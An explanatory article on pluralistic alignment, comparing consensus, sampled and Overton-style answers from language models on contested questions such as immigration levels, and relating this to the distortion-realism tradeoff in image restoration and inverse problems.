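# Should an aligned AI model give a consensus answer or a sample from the range of human views?

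## The question and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Those values differ from person to person, which matters when someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, about something people disagree on. The model can give everyone the same answer, such as a compromise or the majority view. It can pick one view at random, with each view's chance roughly matching the share of people who hold it. Or it can set out several views in one reply. Researchers call the study of this choice pluralistic alignment. A similar choice arises in the older field of inverse problems, where scientists try to recover something they cannot observe from data that fit more than one explanation.

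Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports a June 2026 telephone poll of about a thousand American adults on whether the United States should cut immigration. They split almost evenly, with 35% wanting to keep immigration at its present level, 31% wanting more and 29% wanting less. The other 5% had no opinion. The four replies below are invented examples of how a model might answer the same question.

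- A consensus answer, in this case a compromise: "Immigration should stay close to where it is now. A small cut in some categories, with more visas for jobs that employers cannot fill, would be a fair balance."
- A hedged answer: "This is a complex issue on which thoughtful people differ. The right level depends on a country's needs and priorities."
- A sampled answer: "Yes, cut it. Homes already cost too much, and every new arrival has to live somewhere."
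- An Overton answer: "Americans are split. Those who want less immigration point to housing costs and competition for jobs. Those who want more point to the workers and tax revenue that an ageing country needs. Others think the present level is about right."

Unlike the consensus answer, the sampled answer changes from one asker to the next. If the draws followed the Gallup figures, about 29 of every 100 people would read that immigration should fall and about 31 that it should rise. Neither the hedged answer nor the Overton answer takes a side, but a reader learns nothing about the dispute from the hedged one. The Overton answer is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

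### Three meanings of consensus

"Consensus" can mean several things, so a developer who wants a model to give the consensus answer has to decide what to compute. One option is an average. If wanting less immigration counts as −1, wanting the present level as 0 and wanting more as +1, and people with no opinion are left out, the 2026 average is +0.02, which is close to "leave it as it is". Only 35% of respondents held that view, while about 60% wanted a change, in opposite directions. No view had a majority. It is also hard to say with confidence which view was most common, because "present level" led "more" by four points, and Gallup (2026) puts the margin of sampling error on such figures at four points either way.

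In June 2024 a majority of respondents, 55%, wanted to cut immigration, while 25% wanted to keep it at the present level and 16% wanted to increase it. The average on the same scale was −0.41, which lies between "cut" and "keep" and slightly nearer to "keep". A model built to give the average would have recommended something milder than what most respondents wanted. The average also depends on treating the two steps of the scale as equal, an assumption made by the scorer with no basis in the poll.

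Another idea is common ground, meaning a position that people on most sides accept. In both years 81% of respondents favored a path to citizenship for immigrants who came to the country illegally as children, provided they meet certain requirements. In 2026, 56% of Republicans were in favor. But this is agreement on a related matter, and reporting it would not tell someone who asked whether to cut immigration what people think about the level of immigration.

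### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word). For every possible next word it computes a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these with a random number, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the word after that, and carries on to the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along the way:

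P(reply | question) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × …

Many differently worded replies express the same view. A model's probability of giving a view, such as "cut immigration", is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that express it. Every model therefore has a distribution over views on every question, whether or not anyone designed it, and two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers by chance.

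A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The model computes a raw score for each possible word, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. The textbook's chapter on *Large Language Models* does this for the example above. At a temperature of 1, the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 10 it falls to 0.27, and the four words become almost equally likely. Always choosing the most likely word makes the text generic and repetitive, while sampling at the unaltered probabilities produces too many odd words, so developers often use a temperature somewhat below 1.

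The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose a model answered the immigration question in a single word, with probabilities that matched the 2026 poll exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, "keep" would make up 40% of its answers instead of 35%. At 0.1, it would make up 69%. Close to zero, nearly everyone would receive "keep", so sampling would give the consensus answer, meaning here the view with the most support. Outside developers cannot always adjust the temperature. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests to these two current models.

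Training determines the probabilities. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining rewards the model for matching how often each continuation occurs in that text, so if writers answer a question in different ways, the base model tends to spread its probability over their answers. The proportions reflect the people who wrote the text, and may differ from those in any electorate.

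Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. The model first trains on examples of instructions with good responses. It then trains on pairs of responses, learning to produce the one that a person or another model preferred. Finally, it trains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The second stage is the most directly relevant to disagreement. When the people who judge the pairs have different values, the usual methods fit the model to something like their average preference. This can lead to mode collapse, in which the model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the acceptable ones.

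### Uncertainty and disagreement

A spread of answers can come from missing knowledge or from differing priorities. When someone asks a model how many people moved to the United States last year, it may divide its probability among several figures. Only one figure is right once the asker has defined who counts as having moved, and better data would narrow the spread. But two people who accept all the same figures may still disagree about whether immigration should fall, because one cares most about rents and the other about hospital staffing. More data might not bring them to agree, and no single answer is right for both.

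Real disputes often mix the two. In a separate web survey that month, Gallup asked how legal immigration affects job opportunities for US-born workers. 33% of respondents said the effect was negative, 27% said it was positive, and 36% saw no effect. This is largely a question of fact that economists can study, but people's beliefs about it also shape how much immigration they want.

A model that answers "yes" six times in ten may lack the relevant knowledge or may mirror a divided public, and its probabilities do not show which. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, that a wide spread of answers may reflect real disagreement among people or only the model's uncertainty, and that a narrow spread is correct where the population strongly agrees. Counting how many different answers a model gives is therefore a poor test of whether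 it represents people well.

Even careful definitions can blur the distinction between uncertainty and disagreement. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), whose vocabulary much of the field now uses, call an answer "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A false belief about a factual matter can therefore count as reasonable if enough people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a weak position gets the same standing as a strong one, and suggest that a model might state the support or the certainty for each answer it lists. But a widely held belief can have little evidence behind it, and a reader who sees only the support or only the certainty may mistake one for the other.

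### Three forms of pluralism

On this basis, the same paper defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole Overton window, the set of all reasonable answers to a question, in a single reply, either as a list or as one text that brings them together. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a perspective the asker specifies, such as that of a certain religion, political school or group. This ability is called steerability. None of the four sample replies shows it, because the person who asked about immigration named no perspective.

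Distributional pluralism is a property of many replies taken together. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer and g is a stated group of people. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y. The right side is the share of people in the group who give it, and these shares together form the reference distribution. If 70% of a population holds an opinion, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, put it, the model should produce that opinion 70% of the time. No single reply can pass or fail this test.

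Wu and Bodhwani apply all three kinds of pluralism to an invented case, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply would present three positions, which are to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility would explain that priority and follow it. A distributionally pluralistic model would give the three positions in the same proportions as residents hold them, say 50%, 30% and 20%.

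The model's answers depend heavily on g, the group it is matched to. A model matched to all American adults in the 2026 poll would recommend less immigration in 29% of its replies, compared with 48% if matched to Republicans and 19% if matched to Democrats. The right group for a general assistant with users in many countries is far from obvious, and Sorensen and colleagues list the need to choose one as a limit of the idea. They list three other limits. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected data on what share of people hold each view. A model that matches a population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless a developer first restricts the model to reasonable answers. In settings such as customer support, an answer that varies at random is a defect.

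Sorensen and colleagues also had different uses in mind for each form. They recommend Overton pluralism for advice, where seeing several judgments encourages people to deliberate, and distributional pluralism mainly for research that needs a stand-in for a population, such as trying out a survey before sending it to real respondents. Answering one person's question with one randomly drawn view needs a separate justification, because that person sees only a single draw from the distribution, while a researcher running a simulation sees all of it.

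A consensus answer fits none of the three forms, although a steerable model can still give one to anyone who specifies no perspective. The forms can also conflict. A model that includes every view in every reply cannot also give one view per reply, with each view appearing in proportion to its support.

### Inverse problems

A traffic camera photographs a speeding car at night, and the number plate comes out as a smear. Anyone who knows the plate, the lens and the car's speed can easily calculate what the camera will record. Working out the plate from the picture is an inverse problem, which means recovering an unknown cause from incomplete or noisy data that several causes could explain. The last character might be an 8 or a B, because both would leave nearly the same smear.

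Suppose the 8 is somewhat more probable. Software that restores the picture can blend the two characters, weighted by probability, which gives a gray shape that appears on no real plate. Or it can pick one at random, which gives a crisp, believable plate that may belong to somebody else's car. By the usual measure of error, the blend is on average closer to the truth than the believable picture.

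Disagreement about immigration differs from uncertainty about the license plate, although both require turning a range of possible answers into a single output. In both cases, the output can be a blend that may match none of the possibilities, or it can be just one of them. A compromise on immigration that few people hold is like the gray shape, and a sampled view, stated as a real person might state it, is like the crisp plate. But the car had only one plate, which a clearer photograph would show, whereas the thousand people polled on immigration hold different views, and a more accurate poll would still find them.

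## Why the least-error estimate blurs and a realistic sample errs more

The blend of the 8 and the B has a smaller average error than a random pick because researchers usually score a restoration by its mean squared error. They square the difference between the estimate and the truth, pixel by pixel for an image, and average the squares over many cases. Squaring makes a miss of 2 count four times as much as a miss of 1, so an estimate that is moderately wrong every time can score better than one that is sometimes right and sometimes far off.

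### The estimate with the least error

Let X be the unknown truth, y the data and c any estimate. Given the data, each possible value of X has a posterior probability. Write m for the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by those probabilities, and E[…] for the average of any other quantity with the same weights. Then

E[(X − c)²] = E[(X − m)²] + (m − c)²

This follows from writing X − c as (X − m) + (m − c) and expanding the square. The cross term, 2(m − c) × E[X − m], is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains given the data, and it does not depend on c. The second term is zero only if c equals m. The posterior mean therefore has the least mean squared error, and any other estimate's error is larger by the square of its distance from that mean.

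Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, use an example in which the truth can only be −1, 0 or 1 and an instrument adds random noise to it. Suppose that the three values are equally likely beforehand, that the noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the instrument reads 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives each value n a weight of exp(−(0.5 − n)²/2), because small errors are more common than large ones. The weights are 0.325 for −1 and 0.882 for both 0 and 1. Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, and the posterior mean is

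(−1 × 0.155) + (0 × 0.422) + (1 × 0.422) ≈ 0.27

The estimate with the least average error here is 0.27, which is never the true value, whereas 0 and 1 each have a 42% chance of being exactly right.

### Why averaged images look blurred

Suppose a poor photograph shows a black wall against a white sky, and the data are consistent with the wall ending at any of ten neighboring columns of pixels. The edge is sharp in every possible original, but the average of the ten fades gradually from black to white, because each column in between is black in some originals and white in others. Hair, grass and skin texture average out to smooth patches for the same reason when the data don't determine where each detail lies.

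Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits in pure black and white, plus some blank pictures. They added noise to the pictures and computed the posterior mean, which came out blurred.

A program can avoid blends by returning the single most probable picture, but this distorts the results in another way. In the digit experiment, one picture in eleven was blank, while each digit picture had a prior probability of only 1 in 59,400. As the noise increased, the blank picture was more and more often the most probable. This can also happen with −1, 0 and 1. If 0 has a prior probability of 20% and the other two values have 40% each, 0 is never the most probable value, whatever the instrument reads, so the program never returns it, even though it is correct one time in five. A language model running at a temperature close to zero loses minority opinions in the same way.

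### A posterior sample has twice the squared error

Now suppose that the program draws its estimate at random from the posterior, and call the draw S. The program has no information about the truth beyond the data. Given the data, X and S are therefore two independent draws from one distribution, with the same mean m and the same variance v. Their average squared distance is

E[(X − S)²] = E[(X − m)²] + E[(S − m)²] − 2E[(X − m)(S − m)] = v + v − 0 = 2v

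The last term is zero because the draws are independent. The posterior mean has a squared error of v, the least possible, so a posterior sample has exactly twice the least possible squared error. Blau and Michaeli prove this for images as well as single numbers. It holds for a posterior of any shape with a finite variance and for every reading, so it also holds for the average over all readings. The root-mean-square error of a sample is larger by a factor of √2 (about 1.41).

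For a reading of 0.5 in the example above, the possible answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.11 |
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.04 |
| Posterior mean (0.27) | 0.51 |
| Posterior sample | 1.01 |

Always answering 0 has only slightly more error than the posterior mean. Much of the sample's error comes from cases where the truth is 1 and the draw is −1, or the reverse, each of which has a squared error of 4.

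In return, the samples occur in the right proportions. If a tenth of all number plates end in B, a tenth of the sampled restorations over many smeared photographs also end in B. This assumes the program has the true posterior. Real programs learn an approximation from examples, so a sample's error may not be exactly twice that of the least-error estimate.

### The tradeoff between distortion and realism

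A program's realism depends on how closely the population of its outputs matches the population of real cases. Blau and Michaeli connect this to a guessing game in which an observer sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, and must guess which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d measures how far apart the two populations are, from 0 (identical, so the observer can only guess at random) to 1 (no overlap).

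A program that ignored the damaged photograph and returned a random real one would pass this test perfectly and still be useless. Realism, like distributional pluralism in a language model, is a property of many outputs taken together, and measuring it does not establish whether any one output is correct.

Blau and Michaeli proved that, for any measure of distortion, there is a limit to how realistic an estimator can be at a given level of distortion, and that at this limit reducing distortion never increases realism. They then compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. No program combined the lowest error with the highest realism. The most realistic programs had typical errors nearly 1.41 times as large as those of the most accurate ones, about what the factor of two predicts. Programs far from the limit can still improve both accuracy and realism at once.

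The exact shape of the limit comes from Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*. They measure distortion by mean squared error and realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute this distance, one pairs every output with a real image so that the average squared difference between partners is as small as possible, and takes the square root. The partner need not be the image from which the program made that output. With these two measures the limit is

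D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

Here P is the largest distance from the real distribution that the user will accept, so P = 0 requires full realism. D(P) is the least mean squared error any estimator can have within that limit. D* is the least mean squared error with no limit on distance, which is the posterior mean's error, and P* is the posterior mean's distance from the real distribution. If P is larger than P*, the posterior mean is within the limit, and the "max" makes the extra error zero.

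The added error grows with the square of the distance closed, so closing half the distance adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Full realism adds (P*)², the average squared difference between the two populations under the best pairing. Pairing each posterior mean with the truth behind it gives an average squared difference of D*, so (P*)² is never more than D*. Full realism therefore requires at most twice the least error, and a posterior sample always has exactly twice.

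Freirich and colleagues also show that every point on the curve can be reached by averaging the posterior mean and the best fully realistic estimate for the same data, with suitable weights. They tried this on photographs by mixing the outputs of an accurate program and a realistic one, pixel by pixel. With 12% of the weight on the accurate program, the mixture had nearly the same error as a third, existing program (18.15 against 18.09) and was more realistic.

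### Realism without random draws

The extra error of a realistic sample is easy to compute when everything follows a normal distribution. Let the truth have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the instrument add noise with variance 1. Half of the variance in the readings is then noise, so the posterior mean is half the reading, y/2. The posterior variance is 0.5, so the posterior mean has a mean squared error of 0.5 and a posterior sample has twice that, 1.0.

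The posterior means are unrealistic because they vary too little. The truths have a variance of 1, but the estimates y/2 have a variance of only 0.5. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) partly explains blur the same way. The variance of real images equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. So whenever the data leave any uncertainty, the posterior means vary less than real images and look smooth and low in contrast.

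Stretching the estimates restores the missing variance without adding random noise. Multiplying the reading y by 1/√2, or about 0.71, gives estimates with a variance of exactly 1, so they have the same distribution as the truths. In this example, an estimate of the form a × y has an error of 1 + 2a² − 2a, which is 0.5 at a = 1/2 and 0.586 at a = 1/√2. Freirich and colleagues' formula gives the same error. P* is the difference between the standard deviations of the truths and the least-error estimates, 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and its square is the extra 0.086.

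Full realism therefore costs 17% more squared error in this case, whereas a posterior sample costs 100% more. If the instrument reads 2, the posterior mean is 1, the stretched estimate is always 1.41, and about two-thirds of posterior samples fall between 0.29 and 1.71. How much posterior sampling wastes depends on the quality of the data:

| Noise variance | Error of the posterior mean | Error of the best fully realistic estimate | Error of a posterior sample |
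|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.368 | 1.800 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 1.800 | 1.980 |

With good data, the best realistic estimate adds almost no error, while a random draw doubles the error with almost no benefit. The estimate's advantage over a random draw nearly disappears when the data are very poor.

A rule without randomness also works when the truth can only be −1, 0 or 1. It gives −1 for the lowest third of readings, 0 for the middle third and 1 for the highest third, with boundaries at about −0.58 and 0.58. The three answers then occur equally often, as they should. The average squared error is 0.39 for the posterior mean, 0.53 for this rule and 0.78 for a posterior sample.

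Posterior sampling may have other merits, such as fairness between groups of people, but it is often not the most accurate way to produce realistic results. For images, Freirich and colleagues find it optimal when the data determine some components of the image perfectly and carry no information about the rest, a condition they consider unlikely in most practical cases. Compression is an exception when the file has a fixed size and the sender and receiver share no random numbers. Posterior sampling is then the best way to achieve full realism, with exactly twice the least possible error, according to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026).

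### Invented detail

A realistic restoration has to fill in details that the data do not determine, and some of them will be false. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a hallucination as meaningful-looking content that the restoration procedure introduces or greatly amplifies, and that is not faithful to the original in a way the measurements justify. Blur and missing texture do not necessarily count. Some hallucinations are visible artifacts that a viewer can often spot in the restored image alone, but others look entirely plausible and can be detected only by comparing the image with the original.

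Checking a restoration against the data catches only some invented features. *HalluGen* (2025) separates those that contradict the measurements from those that fit them. A program can detect the first kind by simulating the measurement again, but detecting the second kind requires the original or expert knowledge of the subject. The false number plate is of the second kind, since it would leave nearly the same smear as the real one.

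A restoration can also mislead by leaving something out. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) uses MRI scans taken with fewer measurements to save time. The experimenters added, removed or replaced a detail in a scan while barely changing the measurements. The reconstruction still resembled the unaltered scan, so it would have shown the wrong anatomy at that spot if the altered scan had been the real patient's.

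*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) links realism in image restoration to invented detail. Cohen and colleagues quantify uncertainty with entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The entropy power of the truth given the data is the problem's inherent uncertainty, which no method can remove. They prove that when a restoration method is perfectly realistic, the entropy power of its error is at least twice this inherent uncertainty. They also tested programs that enlarge photographs or fill in missing regions, and none combined low uncertainty with high realism.

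Their theorem concerns a stricter kind of realism than Freirich and colleagues' formula does, because it requires the outputs to match the posterior for each set of data separately. Only posterior sampling does that perfectly. The stretched estimate in the normal example is realistic as a population but fails the stricter test. Its uncertainty on Cohen and colleagues' measure is 0.5, the same as the posterior mean's, because each reading gives a single fixed estimate. Matching the whole posterior therefore requires the doubling, but a program can produce a realistic population of images without it.

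A program can score low on this measure and still produce false details. For example, it adds no randomness if it always restores a certain smear as the same wrong plate. Entropy power measures how widely errors spread, not how many details are false. It is also very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound in their experiments. Their results support the claim that realistic programs make larger and more varied errors more strongly than they support any estimate of how much detail is false.

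Whether blur or false detail does more harm depends on the use. Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more than a natural appearance. A doctor who sees a blurred patch at least knows that the scan does not show what is there, but may mistake a sharp false detail for a real one. One remedy is to show the user several distinct restorations.

### Programs that imitate a random draw

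Many restoration programs are deterministic, meaning they always return the same output for the same input. A developer may still want the outputs to show all the variety of the posterior. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved that such a program must be erratic. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, must grow without limit as the program's input-output pairs approach the distribution of real pairs.

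A deterministic program has only one output for each input. If a smear could come from an 8 or a B, the program can produce both only by switching between them for almost identical smears. Tiny, meaningless differences in the data then determine which one it produces, as a random number generator would.

Ohayon and colleagues tested this on well-known programs for enlarging photographs. They changed each pixel of the input by at most one gray level, too little for a person to notice, and chose the changes to have a large effect on the output. The programs whose outputs best matched real pairs tended to have the largest changes in output.

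In another experiment, they shrank 1,000 photographs of faces, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a program that produces sharp faces. They then made barely visible changes to the inputs, designed to make a separate program classify the restored faces as female. The share classified as female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%, and features such as makeup and jewelry appeared in the restored faces. The same attack failed on a program they had trained only to minimize error, which gives blurry results. With that program, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

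A realistic estimate need not have this instability. The stretched estimate in the normal example has no randomness either, and its outputs have a fully realistic distribution, but it changes by only 0.71 for every unit of change in the reading. It can be stable without randomness because it is not designed to match the posterior, whereas a program designed to do that has to be either random or unstable.

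### Methods that move along the curve

Blau and Michaeli described a general way to choose a point on the curve. The developer trains a program on the sum of two penalties, one for error and one that a second network assigns when it can tell the outputs from real images. Putting more weight on the second penalty makes the outputs sharper but less accurate. On the noisy digits, one such program's outputs were nearly as realistic as random real digits and had much lower error. But this training is hard to keep stable, and the developer has to train a separate program for each point on the curve.

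Newer methods aim more directly at the best fully realistic estimate. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) does this in two stages. One network learns to predict the posterior mean, which gives an accurate but blurred image. A second network learns which way to move from the blurred image toward the real one, and makes the move in small steps (25 in the main tests). The method first adds a little noise to the blurred image, because the second network would otherwise have trouble producing detail that the image lacks. Without this noise, and if the equation that governs the steps has a unique solution, the result is fully realistic and its error is never larger than a posterior sample's. In the normal example, the method produces exactly the stretched estimate.

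Ohayon and colleagues compared their new method with ten others on 3,000 damaged photographs of faces. Two common scores summarize the results. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is higher when the error is lower, and a loss of 3 decibels means about twice the squared error. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the restored images as a group with real ones and is lower when the two groups are more alike. The new method had the best score on both, with a PSNR of 26.37 and an FID of 37.46. The next most realistic method had an FID of 38.43 but a PSNR of only 24.80, or roughly 40% more squared error. The next most accurate had a PSNR of 26.21 and an FID of 41.53.

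These rival methods differed in design and training, so Ohayon and colleagues also trained several methods with the same type of network and the same settings. In most tasks their method had a clearly lower error than networks trained to draw posterior samples, with no loss of realism, as the theory predicts. The exception was removing noise, where a simpler method that starts from the noisy image did about as well.

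Users may want to choose the balance after training. Zilberstein and colleagues built a single model that lets them do this by changing a setting called the lookahead. The model is a flow map. An ordinary flow model turns noise into an image in many small steps and predicts the direction of each one, while a flow map predicts the average direction over a longer stretch of the path. The lookahead sets the length of that stretch. With the shortest lookahead, the model removes noise by returning the posterior mean. With the longest, it returns an image from the end of the path, where outputs follow the distribution of real images. For normally distributed data with the same variance in every direction, they proved that changing the lookahead follows Freirich and colleagues' curve exactly.

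The match is only approximate for photographs. To restore a photograph, the program alternates between adjusting the image to fit the data and removing noise with the chosen lookahead. Zilberstein and colleagues measured the results at both extremes of this setting on human and animal faces, averaging over 100 images.

| Task | PSNR, shortest to longest lookahead | FID, shortest to longest lookahead |
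|---|---|---|
| Human faces, 90% of pixels missing | 27.29 to 26.03 | 48.88 to 46.79 |
| Human faces, motion blur | 29.79 to 29.42 | 53.65 to 52.61 |
| Animal faces, 90% of pixels missing | 24.99 to 23.23 | 13.49 to 9.11 |
| Animal faces, motion blur | 25.40 to 23.31 | 20.37 to 14.04 |

In every row the images became more realistic and less accurate. The largest drop in accuracy, 2.09 decibels, means about 62% more squared error, whereas a perfect posterior sample would double it. The comparison is loose because the longest lookahead does not reach full realism. When 90% of the pixels were missing, a method that aims at posterior samples produced slightly more realistic and slightly less accurate images, with an FID of 8.69 and a PSNR of 23.08 on the animal faces.

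When a large square was missing from the middle of the picture, the tradeoff of accuracy for realism was no longer steady at the longest lookaheads. Training was also slow, taking about ten days on eight GPUs for the human faces, compared with four days for an ordinary flow model.

Other methods control the balance without training a new model. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (Wang, Bi and Zhang, 2026) rescales one part of an existing image generator's denoising process and proves that this reaches the best possible tradeoff for normally distributed data. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the most probable image, adds noise to it, and draws a posterior sample starting from that noisy image.

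## What an average answer is, and when sampling costs accuracy

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favor). Forty-five choose 1, ten choose 3 and forty-five choose 5. A model has to reply with one number, which a scorer compares with the rating of a person picked at random from the group. The best reply depends on the loss function, which is how the scorer measures error, so choosing a loss function also means choosing a kind of consensus.

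### Each measure of error has its own consensus

The mean minimizes average squared error, as it does for images. Here the mean is 3, and its average squared error is 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.6.

The median minimizes total absolute error, where absolute error is the distance between the reply and a person's rating. Moving the reply slightly upward brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone below it, so the total distance stops falling once half the people are on each side. The median is also 3.

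Exact match gives credit only when the reply is identical to the person's rating, so it favors the most common answer, here 1 or 5, which are tied. The table also includes a sampled answer, drawn in proportion to how many people gave each rating.

| Reply | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 (mean and median) | 3.6 | 1.80 | 10% |
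| Sampled answer | 7.2 | 1.98 | 41.5% |
| Always 1 (most common, tied with 5) | 7.6 | 2.00 | 45% |

Replying 3 gives the smallest error on two measures and by far the largest on the other. Sampling has twice the squared error of the mean, as the previous section showed it must, but only 10% more absolute error than the median.

In a less symmetrical survey, the three kinds of consensus can all differ. If 40% choose 1, 35% choose 4 and 25% choose 5, the most common answer is 1, the mean is 3.05 and the median is 4. A model could report strong opposition, near neutrality or mild support, and each would be the best single answer by some measure. The most common answer also depends on how the survey divides the options. If 4 and 5 were merged into "in favor", that would become the most common answer, with 60%. The mean relies on equal steps between the points of the scale, the median needs only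 an agreed order of answers, and the most common answer needs neither.

### The most central text

Replies in words have no numerical scale, but a program can still score how similar two texts are, for instance by counting the words they share. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses such a score to choose a reply. It returns the candidate text y′ with the least expected loss,

R(y′) = Σ P(y | x) × L(y, y′)

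where x is the question, y runs over the possible replies and L is large when two texts differ. Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, so in practice the program draws perhaps 30 replies from the model, compares each with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. The result is the most central of the sampled replies. If the score counts only identical texts, the method returns the most common reply.

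Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, showed why the most common reply can be a poor choice for text. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. For Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, the samples together covered less than 1% of the model's probability on average, and for most sentences no two samples were the same. When probability is spread this thinly, the most likely text is close to arbitrary. Earlier research had found that it was often an empty string. An empty translation has almost nothing in common with the other samples, so scoring translations by their similarity to the samples rules it out.

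Eikema and Aziz compared the methods with METEOR, a score for closeness to a human translation. Averaged over all six translation directions on test sentences, a single random sample scored 22.4, the most central of 30 samples scored 28.8, and beam search, the usual approximate search for the likeliest text, scored 28.6. Beam search still scored higher on German, where the models had far more training data. Choosing whichever of the 30 samples was closest to the human translation gave a score of 32.0, so the samples often contained a better translation than the most central one.

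Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, point out that the same procedure is a form of range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. The sampled texts are both the voters and the candidates. If the voters were texts written by people, the winner would be the most central human answer instead of the model's most central answer.

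Flaws in the similarity score affect which answer wins. Bertsch and colleagues cite findings that one common score favors short sentences and that another allows more errors in names and numbers. A lenient score can also favor the middle. If ratings in the survey counted as similar when they were within two points of each other, 3 would match all 100 people and 1 would match only 55. Similarly, a bland reply that overlaps a little with every view might be more central than a clear statement of any one view. But the method only selects from existing answers, so it could not have returned 3 if nobody had chosen it.

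### Why a random answer never beats the best fixed one

Suppose the model gives answer k with probability q_k, and that answer has expected loss L_k. The expected loss of drawing at random is then

Σ q_k L_k

The expected loss from sampling is a weighted average of the losses of the individual answers, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. For one decision with a fixed loss, some fixed answer therefore always does at least as well on average as any random draw, but not every fixed answer does. In the survey, sampling has a lower squared error than always answering 1, but not lower than always answering 3.

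For a question of fact, suppose a model's probabilities are accurate and it considers one answer 70% likely and another 30% likely. Always giving the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. A sampled answer is right only when the draw and the truth coincide. Because the draw is independent of the truth, the chance that both are answer k is p_k × p_k, and the total is the sum of the squared probabilities:

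P(correct) = Σ p_k² = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Sampling therefore lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. The sum of the squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability, because replacing one factor in each square with the largest probability never lowers the sum and makes it equal to that probability. Sampling matches the accuracy of always giving the likeliest answer only when all the possible answers are equally likely, or when one is certain. With two possible answers, the loss is greatest when their probabilities are 75% and 25%, where sampling lowers accuracy from 75% to 62.5%. Lowering the temperature recovers part of the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70/30 model would give the likelier answer about 84% of the time and be right about 64% of the time.

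The survey's 41.5% comes from the same sum, 0.45² + 0.10² + 0.45². Sampling lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points there because the two largest groups are equal in size.

### What can make sampling the better choice

The result above covers one decision with a fixed loss, and it no longer settles the matter if either condition changes. For example, a developer might require the whole set of replies to be realistic. Always answering 3 or always answering 1 would fail that requirement. A better measure of error would not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli proved that even if a measure has a single best estimator whose outputs match the real distribution, an arbitrarily small change in the problem can destroy the match. A developer who wants representative replies has to require them separately.

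The survey model has no data about the individual asker, so it cannot match the population with less error than a random draw, though restoration programs often can. Matching the population therefore doubles its squared error, from 3.6 to 7.2.

Sampling can also help when someone will see many draws. Suppose the right answer has a 30% chance of appearing in each draw. In nine draws, it wins a majority vote only 10% of the time but appears at least once 96% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that for any such question, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting falls to zero while the chance that at least one sample is right rises to one. The extra draws help only if someone can recognize the right answer, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of a program.

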